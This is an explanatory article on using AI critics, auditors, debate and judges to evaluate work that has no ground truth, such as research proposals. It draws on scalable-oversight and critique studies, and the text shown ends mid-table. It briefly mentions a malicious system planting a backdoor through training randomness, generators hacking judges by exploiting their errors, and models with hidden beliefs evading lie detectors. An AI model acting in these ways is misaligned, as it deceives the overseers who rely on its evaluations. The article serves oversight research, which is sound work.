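# Adversarial review, red-team passes and debate as evaluators where no ground truth exists

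## What a synthetic evaluator is and when it is needed

A synthetic evaluator is a procedure in which AI models criticise a piece of work and a judge turns the criticism into a verdict, a choice between candidates or a reward for training. It is meant for work that has no ground truth, meaning no answer or test that somebody could use to check the work independently of anyone's opinion. Most research proposals, policy advice and philosophical arguments are of this kind. The best-known procedures are adversarial review, the red-team pass and debate. Much of the research on them comes from people studying how humans could supervise AI systems that outperform humans.

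Computer code is an example of work with a ground truth. A programmer who fixes a bug can run unit tests, short programs that feed the code particular inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones, so nobody has to find the fix persuasive. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had the model Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair 500 real software faults, and 425 of its patches passed every hidden test. An AI auditor then wrote further tests, which counted only if the model's patch failed and the known correct patch passed. It found such tests for 134 of the 425 patches. So even here the ground truth is partial, though a test that anyone could run settled each dispute. Testing also requires someone to have worked out what the code should do. When the model had to write that specification itself, from the bug report and the existing code, only 56% of its attempts survived an audit. The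 others usually failed because they left out part of the required behaviour.

Now suppose a team submits a research proposal asking for four months to train a small language model that reads a larger model's answers and flags the dishonest ones. The team claims that the flagging will carry over to topics the small model never saw in training. The proposal has no hidden tests to run, and the published evidence is relevant but not decisive. In *Did you lie?* (2026), four lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lies. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on internal activations or word probabilities performed much worse. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the team's, in which a detector is trained on one type of lie and scored on others. Both papers concern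 new kinds of lying rather than the new topics in the team's claim.

### Three kinds of question

Anyone can answer some of a funder's questions about the proposal in an afternoon, such as whether the dataset exists and whether the computing budget adds up. Whether the flagging carries over to new topics also has a definite answer, but finding it takes four months. The project won't settle a few other questions, such as whether a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training should count as dishonest, or whether success against today's models is good evidence about more capable ones.

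*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is a small-scale study of a case where the answers can be found but take a lot of work to get. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold fixed in advance, and ranked their proposals. Other model instances then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank. The forecasts beat a base rate, but Kanke could not show that the models' first choices were any better than the experiments they had written down first. The results also still required judgement. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea and three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it, but one of the four missed its target because its threshold was 8 percentage points, while the others had set 5.

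Researchers usually don't carry out every idea they consider, so someone has to choose among them. Citations and awards arrive months or years after that choice, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out, and they reflect the execution and the authors as well as the idea. Asking experts at the outset gives a weak signal. The same paper cites a blind study in which experts agreed on only 56.1% of idea rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two conferences. Kanke recounts a blind comparison in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

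The questions that outlast the project belong to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls conceptual research. In this kind of research, people think, argue and come to a view without an answer to check it against. Philosophy is the standard case. Forecasting the distant future also counts, because the answer arrives only after people need to evaluate the forecast. In empirical research, by contrast, experiments can contradict a bad idea. Carlsmith groups mathematics with the empirical sciences because its methods of checking are strong. Whether research is conceptual depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much insight it took, so Einstein's relativity, which made testable predictions, doesn't count. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research compared with the sciences, though not a worthless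 one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give a definition that is easier to apply in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. A conceptual question has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, yet people can make progress on it by considering arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, however hard it is to find out. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In the study of voting, for example, it is a conceptual question which properties a voting rule ought to have, but a mathematical one whether a set of axioms contradicts itself.

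A lack of clear criteria is not always a problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks without such criteria fuzzy, and note that people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify how. They worry instead about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

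An evaluator's purpose depends on how easily an answer can be checked. When a check is easy to run, an evaluator can at most supplement it, as the auditor did with the patches. When a check is hard to run, the evaluator predicts a result that may arrive later, and someone can then score the prediction. Conceptual questions produce no such result, so the evaluator's judgments on them can't be scored this way.

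### Generator, critic and judge

The generator, which some papers call the proposer, is the model that produces the work being evaluated. The critic looks for flaws in the work and states objections. The judge, a person or a model, reads the work and the objections and decides. A weak judge is less capable at the task than the generator it evaluates, as humans would be when judging AI systems that outperform them.

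In a single attempt, the generator answers and no critic reviews the answer. Adversarial review adds a critic that reads the finished work and lists objections, and the judge decides which are valid and how much they matter. In a red-team pass, the attacker has the narrower task of constructing a specific case in which the work fails, such as an input to a program or a hostile actor's response to a policy. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposing sides before the judge, and each can attack the other's arguments.

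Take the flagging proposal again. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer of research drafts, and one of them is to ask whether the planned evidence would look the same if the idea were false. Here it might. Suppose the team produced all its dishonest answers with one prompt, and that prompt happens to make answers longer. A small model that had learned nothing except length would then do well on every unseen topic. A judge could read the proposal three times without thinking of this. Once a critic has raised it, the judge can have a program compare the lengths in a few minutes. (Such a program is a validator, an outside check that can settle one narrow objection.)

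Adversarial review, red-team passes and debate all rest on the hope that a flaw may be easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out than to find. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this idea into its definition of a critique, which must include a witness, such as a counterexample, that lets a verifier evaluate the claim.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, people who could never build a smartphone can compare two. Leike cited critique experiments from that year in which a model helped people find 50% more flaws. He also cited peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept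 or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides more direct evidence from difficult mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and each judged steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones. A model that approved every step would be right only as often as its steps were correct, so the higher scores reflect some ability to tell good steps from bad. Mathematics has exact standards, though. In domains without them, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes, the verifier can judge quality only approximately, and using it to select work raises the expected quality without guaranteeing that any given piece is correct.

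Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours. Work built to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. A commenter on *a minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier Leike essay, argued that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer, and that under this pressure evaluation is not easier than generation at all. This is the worry about judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of doing better work. Whether evaluation is easier than generation therefore depends heavily on how hard the generator has been optimised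 against the judge.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can accept bad work or reject good work. Suppose it rules on 100 pieces of work, 80 of them good and 20 bad, with these results:

| | Work is good | Work is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 |

The judge accepted half the bad work. It was right 86 times out of 100, but a judge that accepted everything would have been right 80 times.

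Precision and recall measure how well a judge catches bad work. Suppose a set of work contains 20 bad pieces, and a judge rejects 14 pieces, 10 of which are bad. Its precision, the share of its rejections that were deserved, is 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Its recall, the share of bad work that it caught, is 10 out of 20, or 0.50. For a critic, precision is the share of its objections that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. False objections, which point to flaws that are not in the work, lower precision.

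The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.59 for bad work and 0.92 for good work. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.75, and gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. The judge that accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.44.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells at once and measures how closely verdicts follow the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). Multiply the two correct cells, subtract the product of the two wrong cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

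(76 × 10 − 10 × 4) / √(86 × 14 × 80 × 20) ≈ 0.52

For a judge that accepts everything the formula divides zero by zero, and by convention the coefficient is then 0.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose macro-F1 because accuracy would overstate the quality of a judge that leans towards one verdict. This risk was real in their experiments, which compared debate with consultancy, where one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Judges in consultancy tended to agree with whatever they heard. The paper also argues that when verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward. The balance may differ for a funder. A bad proposal that wins four months of funding will probably disappoint somebody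 eventually, but if the funder rejects a good one, nobody runs it and the mistake never comes to light.

### Where an evaluator can be scored

All of these measures depend on the table's column headings, which require someone to know which work was good. Nobody knows this for the work that most needs a synthetic evaluator. Most experiments therefore use tasks whose answers are known to the researchers but hidden from the judge, so that the researchers can count the judge's errors. Whether the results carry over to work without known answers is a separate question. Elasky and colleagues tested code and logic puzzles because these have known answers, and they call transfer to fuzzier domains a hypothesis.

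The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that still works after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Since no model then broadly exceeded human ability, the paper adopted a design called sandwiching, from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

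In the first trial, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts. Participants worked on specialised exam questions, or had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. They beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results come from four people per task and 100 questions each, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model's best result. But in two later studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that extra forms of assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, applying it to non-experts who steer a model as it drafts software requirements.

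Sandwiching needs experts whose verdict everyone accepts. The main example in Cotra's essay was medical advice, and one commenter objected that people mostly agree on the standards for judging such advice but dispute the standards for ethical questions.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of substitute task: work that specialists can judge and laypeople cannot, and finished research whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Carlsmith adds planted flaws, which are errors that researchers insert on purpose, for example into a philosophical argument, to see whether an evaluator helps people find them. Finished research is probably the closest match for the flagging proposal. One could collect past projects on lie detection, hide the results, and ask the evaluator which claims held up. This would test its judgement on whether flagging carries over to new topics, but not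 on whether the team has the right notion of dishonesty, because the finished projects have no result that settles that question.

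## Choosing what to judge: criteria, arguments and consistency

A funder who wants a verdict on the flagging proposal first has to decide what the judge should assess. The most direct option is the conclusion, here whether the flagging will carry over to new topics. The judge could also score the whole proposal against a written list of criteria (a rubric) or rate individual arguments for and against it. Or the funder could ask a model many related questions and check whether its answers are consistent, without deciding whether any of them is true.

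Conceptual questions have no agreed answer, so judging conclusions works badly, and Cooper and colleagues rate arguments instead. They point out that opponents in a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments matter, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall, is that people's moral reactions to some cases depend on more than the consequences. Another is that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to argue with. Context also helps in rating an argument. If a text defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, the second objection hardly matters.

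Someone still has to turn the rated arguments into a decision. Cooper and colleagues assume that good ratings help with this, mainly because people usually reach philosophical views by considering arguments. That assumption seems reasonable, but it rests on an observation about people rather than an experimental result.

### The LMCA dataset

Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short position texts, arguments against them, and expert ratings of those arguments from 0 to 1. It covers subjects including decision theory, ethics, AI risk and politics. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 it held 560 positions, 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. The rubric and examples below come from the original paper, which describes an earlier version with 951 rated critiques of 442 positions.

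| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the criticism? (0 is best) |
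| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, that either would be enough for Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X completely would lower Z to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. A critique that only halves the chance of X has a strength of 0.5. The product is about 0.17, which matches the one-sixth fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

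Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a disagreement between raters that doesn't matter. Critics rarely state exactly which claim they are attacking, so one rater may see a weak attack on a central claim where another sees a strong attack on a minor one. For example, one critique disputes that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, frees voters from strategic thinking. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32. Raters then adjust the product for insight, clarity and errors to get an overall score, and both chose 0.35.

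Some of the rubric's rules target easy ways to look critical. A critique should generally score zero if its only objection is that the position fails to justify its claims. Pointing out that most philosophers disagree adds nothing to a critique's strength. A good critique with a bad illustration loses correctness but usually keeps its strength, because the good argument is still there.

### A plausible critique that scores zero

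Many philosophers hold that purely descriptive premises, about what is the case, can never establish what somebody ought to do. One position in LMCA presents a purported counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are descriptive and the conclusion is moral.

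According to the first critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. The critique sounds right, and three raters gave it full marks for centrality and clarity, but they scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.10, and its overall quality at 0, 0 and 0.05.

A better critique attacks the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. If they are, then whenever she believes that somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. The premise is therefore a moral claim, although it looks like a description of her reliability. This critique scored 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 overall.

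Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", so a judge that looked only at conclusions could not tell them apart. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It noted that the premise only describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise implicitly contained moral content. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

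Human raters disagree as well. In one test, four to six people rated 52 critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Three large disagreements remained. One was over a thought experiment about freedom that compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed them at birth. Four raters' overall scores for that critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because some found the comparison more intuitive than others did. In another case, raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on its strength. This supports rating arguments rather than conclusions, but the raters were a small group of researchers, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

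### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues at Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research introduced in August 2026. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, a set of consistency tests, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory that do have correct answers. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models may well score higher.

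The team puts the ceiling at about 91. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even the best possible judge would not match them exactly. The team estimates from the agreement between raters that this judge would score about 85. Perfect answers on the other two parts would score 100 each, giving a weighted total of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

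The ceiling is therefore a limit on what the index can measure, not on how good conceptual reasoning can get. A model could in principle exceed it by learning the raters' personal habits. The earlier paper warned of a cruder shortcut. A judge could do well partly by recognising the style of a critique, because the long critiques the team wrote were almost always strong, while model-written ones were disproportionately weak.

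### Testing whether answers fit together

Consistency tests need no expert ratings. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed them for systems whose individual answers are hard to verify, such as a superhuman chess program or a model that forecasts events.

Let A be the claim that the flagging carries over to new topics, and B the claim that the team finishes within four months. Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B). Suppose one copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.60, and another copy gives "A and B" 0.65. At least one answer is wrong, and we can tell this without running the project. P(A and B) must also be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, so if the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.70, it must give "A and B" at least 0.30.

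Small inconsistencies between probabilities matter more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) divides the gap between two probabilities p and q by the square root of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), with a small constant added inside the root. Without the constant, the gap between 0.65 and 0.60 scores 0.07, while the gap between 0.06 and 0.01 scores 0.19.

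ACCoRD applies such rules to conceptual questions. Models generated almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Some of them concern preferences instead of probabilities. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) describes three such tests. A judge that prefers proposal 1 to proposal 2, and proposal 2 to proposal 3, should prefer 1 to 3. Its choice should not depend on which proposal it reads first. If it calls proposal 1 better than proposal 2, it should call 2 worse than 1.

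Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a model's answers on that subject, but passing is only weak evidence that they are right. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset that scores factual accuracy and reasoning separately, defines consistency as how well a model's beliefs cohere "regardless of what those beliefs are". A nineteenth-century physicist could have held consistent beliefs about the luminiferous aether, which does not exist. Similarly, a model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to A and 0.90 to "A and B" passes the first test above, even if the flagging has no chance of working.

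A consistency check can miss many errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied 400 answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had marked 562 errors in the answers. A judge that saw only the answers found 65% of the errors, but it also raised about 12 false objections per error-free answer. When the researchers added a detector for contradictions within each answer, false objections fell to about 4, but the judge found only 30% of the errors. Most of the errors contradicted the passages but not the rest of the answer.

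### Rubrics written for one task

LMCA applies one rubric to every critique. Developers also write a separate rubric for each task and use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this with checklists for medical and science questions, and reported gains both on evaluations with rubrics and on tasks with checkable answers. Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a reward for the right final answer ignores bad reasoning, which a rubric can penalise.

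A rubric only works if its criteria can be scored accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses tasks involving images and text, therefore sorts each task's criteria into checkable and fuzzy ones. For a checkable criterion, a model extracts the relevant part of the answer and a program compares it with the right value. A model judge scores the fuzzy criteria.

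Rubrics leave out whatever their authors did not think of. If nobody considered that dishonest answers might be longer, no criterion covers it, and the proposal can get full marks despite a fatal flaw. Adding up points also means that a clear budget, a good literature review and a sensible timetable can outweigh a test that proves nothing. A model trained against a rubric may learn to satisfy its wording without doing better work.

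Kumar and colleagues measured how explicit requirements affect a judge's search for errors in answers based on retrieved passages. Stating what counted as a defect removed about 3.6 false objections per error-free answer but did not help the judge find more errors. The improvement in finding errors came entirely from showing it the passages. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned analysis had failed, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it fits the worry about omissions, since a judge that knows what to object to also needs the material in which a flaw would show up.

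### What the judge needs to see

One assistant, asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, replied that the passages did not settle it. The judge approved this cautious answer three times without seeing the passages. When it was shown them, it found one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Using a more capable judge did not make up for missing passages. The most capable judge in the study had an F1 score of 0.217 without them, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them.

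Kumar and colleagues found that the number of acceptable answers affects whether a judge does just as well with a reference answer, meaning one that people already accept as correct. They compared news summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways, with factual questions that have a single answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flagged and the share of sound items that it left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

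| What the judge saw besides the work | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the news article, and 70% when it also had a good reference summary. This is probably because the judge treats a sentence as unsupported if it is missing from the reference, even when the article supports it. The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, and the result on single-answer questions comes from an exploratory run, but both held up when the researchers repeated them. Part of the reference's advantage on single-answer questions is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

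A research proposal is more like a news summary, because many different designs could be good. If the funder shows the judge a previously successful proposal as a model answer, the judge may well mark down a sound design for being different. It would be safer to give the judge the papers the proposal cites, the description of its dataset and the funder's requirements.

Feedback from a judge that has not seen the requirements can make a text worse when it is revised. In another of the study's experiments, models revised text that had to follow specific instructions, and a program checked how many of the requirements it met. The text met 84% before revision, 70% after revision with feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when models were just told to revise.

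### Four criteria for the flagging proposal

The funder could give the judge these criteria along with the source material:

1. The planned test would come out differently if the small model had learned something other than dishonesty, such as the length of the answers.
2. No test topic appears in the training data, and the proposal states in advance what score would count as failure.
3. The definition of dishonesty covers hard cases, including a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training, and the proposal gives reasons for where it draws the line.
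4. The proposal claims no more than its test can show. Success on new topics, for example, would not show that the small model can catch new kinds of lying.

A program can do much of the assessment for the second criterion, but the third is conceptual, so the judge can only rate the team's reasons.

The judge can then rate each objection for centrality and strength. The objection about length is highly central, because if it holds, the main result means nothing. Its strength is uncertain until somebody compares the lengths. Under LMCA's rubric, an objection to a proposed experiment keeps its full strength even if a small change to the experiment would answer it. That makes sense for rating critiques, but a funder has to choose between rejecting the proposal and asking the team for a better set of prompts. So the funder should also have the judge record how easily the team could fix each flaw.

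## Adversarial review: getting objections and checking that they are real

Even when a judge has criteria for the flagging proposal, someone still has to find its flaws, and in adversarial review the critic does this. Critics also report flaws that don't exist, as the judge in Kumar and colleagues' study often did, so a second model, the auditor, can check each objection before the judge relies on it.

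A full review could run like this:

1. Give the critic the work, the original task and the source material in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the generator's notes or earlier conversation.
2. Ask for specific objections, each tied to a quoted passage.
3. Have the auditor check every objection against the work and the sources, and run a validator wherever one could settle the matter.
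4. Send the surviving objections to the author, who revises the work or answers them.
5. Repeat with a new critic until a rule fixed in advance ends the review.

### Reasons for each step

A model that has just written something tends to judge it too leniently. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write and check mathematical proofs. When one model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. A fresh context removes the earlier reasoning, but the model still has the same tendencies. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models find errors in reasoning about audio, some of the best critics did worse on their own reasoning than on that of other models. So a different model is probably a better critic, if one of similar ability is available. The critic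 should also see the original request word for word, since a summary by the generator could pass on any misunderstanding.

Quotations make objections easier to check. CriticGPT, an OpenAI code critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), attaches each comment to a quoted section of the answer. An auditor can check an objection to a particular sentence against the text, but has nothing to look up if the objection is only "The evaluation lacks rigour". If the objection is to an omission, such as a missing control experiment, the critic can quote the claim that the omission undermines. Specificity isn't enough. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which trains critics alongside the generator, also scores whether a critique addresses the most important issues and is grounded in the text.

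The case for an auditor again depends on a flaw being easier to check than to find. The author should have a chance to reply because some objections come from a misreading, and revising to satisfy a false objection can damage good work.

When to stop reviewing is less obvious, because a critic told to find flaws can nearly always add another quibble, but one clean review may only mean that the critic missed something. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) accept the work if the critic and the auditor agree at once that it has no flaws. Otherwise the author revises it and a new review begins. The critic and the auditor have at most five exchanges on each version.

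### Helping people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the critique experiment that Leike cited. OpenAI models answered questions about a text, such as where a story was set. One story described a quiet king and was signed "Minecraft Steve". The model wrote that it took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was actually set in a video game.

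The researchers asked people to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model. The people with help found about 50% more flaws, but they might have accepted false objections. To test this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Those writers then judged the criticisms.

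| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

So the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the ones people wrote alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though people also found more serious ones. The task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

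The same study found that a model can detect a flaw without stating it. The researchers generated two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model gave the probability that each answer was flawed, and they kept the answer with the lower probability. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they kept the answer whose stated flaw a person judged less serious. On the summaries, choosing by probability worked better, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI concluded that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

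Part of the gap may arise because a model responds to the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without detecting a flaw in the summary it is judging. The gap appeared on a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better than the probabilities. Still, a funder could ask the critic for the probability of a serious flaw as well as a list of objections, and ask again if the probability is high but the list is empty.

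### A critique can be wrong and the revision better

Later in 2022, Anthropic used critiques to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, then rewrote it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later ones helped less.

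Bai and colleagues then checked whether the critique was necessary by asking for a revision directly. Smaller models did better with a critique, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The researchers found that many critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. A better revision is therefore weak evidence that the objection behind it was right. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

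Saunders and colleagues found something similar. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. Picking the best of several revisions made without a critique worked about as well or better.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the same critique-and-revise step as the first phase of training Claude models under an earlier set of principles, which Anthropic replaced in January 2026.

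### Flaws caught and flaws invented

CriticGPT extended Saunders and colleagues' work to larger models and more realistic tasks. To train it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly. The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for, and raters agreed less often about which critique was better when the code had no planted bug.

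CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On errors that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. But the model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

The two results are connected. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

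score + bonus × number of quoted passages

where the score predicts how highly people would rate the critique. Suppose critique A scores 1.0 and quotes three passages, while critique B scores 0.7 and quotes five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, A wins by 1.3 to 1.2. With a bonus of 0.2, B wins by 1.7 to 1.6. Raising the bonus catches more bugs and lets in more false objections. The researchers did not know which balance was best for training.

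Adding a person improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false or trivial objections. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete the bad ones, wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's. Their critiques had fewer false or trivial objections than the model's, though still more than people wrote alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that heavily. The comparison probably overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Readers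 found no serious problem in about three quarters of those answers.

### When an objection is worth raising

OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some real bugs to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh up an objection like this:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

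Suppose an objection to the flagging proposal has a 30% chance of being right. It takes one day to check, saves 80 working days on a doomed project if it is right, and delays the team by two days if it is wrong. Its expected value is 0.3 × 80 − 1 − 0.7 × 2, or 21.6 days. With these numbers, it is worth raising even at a 4% chance of being right. A complaint about wording can be certainly correct and still take more time to read than it saves. A funder should therefore accept more false alarms about fatal flaws than a programmer would accept about small bugs, provided somebody can check the objections.

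OpenAI's reviewer could also run code and read the whole project, whereas many earlier tools saw little beyond the changed lines. With this access, it found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate measures usefulness only roughly, since authors may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

In Anthropic's code reviewer, several agents look for different kinds of bug, and then, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a separate verification step compares each possible bug with how the code behaves. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes any false findings that engineers ignored without marking.

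### When the critic and the auditor agree too easily

An auditor helps only if it will disagree with the critic. Qiu and Gill's system has a generator (their "main agent"), a critic (their "reviewer") and an auditor (their "critic"). The generator edits the work only after the critic and auditor have exchanged comments and settled on a review. All three roles use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

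Qiu and Gill first tested the system on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Method | Agents | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 77% |
| Generator criticises its own code | 1 | 77% |
| One separate critic | 2 | 77% |
| Two independent critics | 3 | 75% |
| Three critics and a chair who combines their reviews | 5 | 82% |
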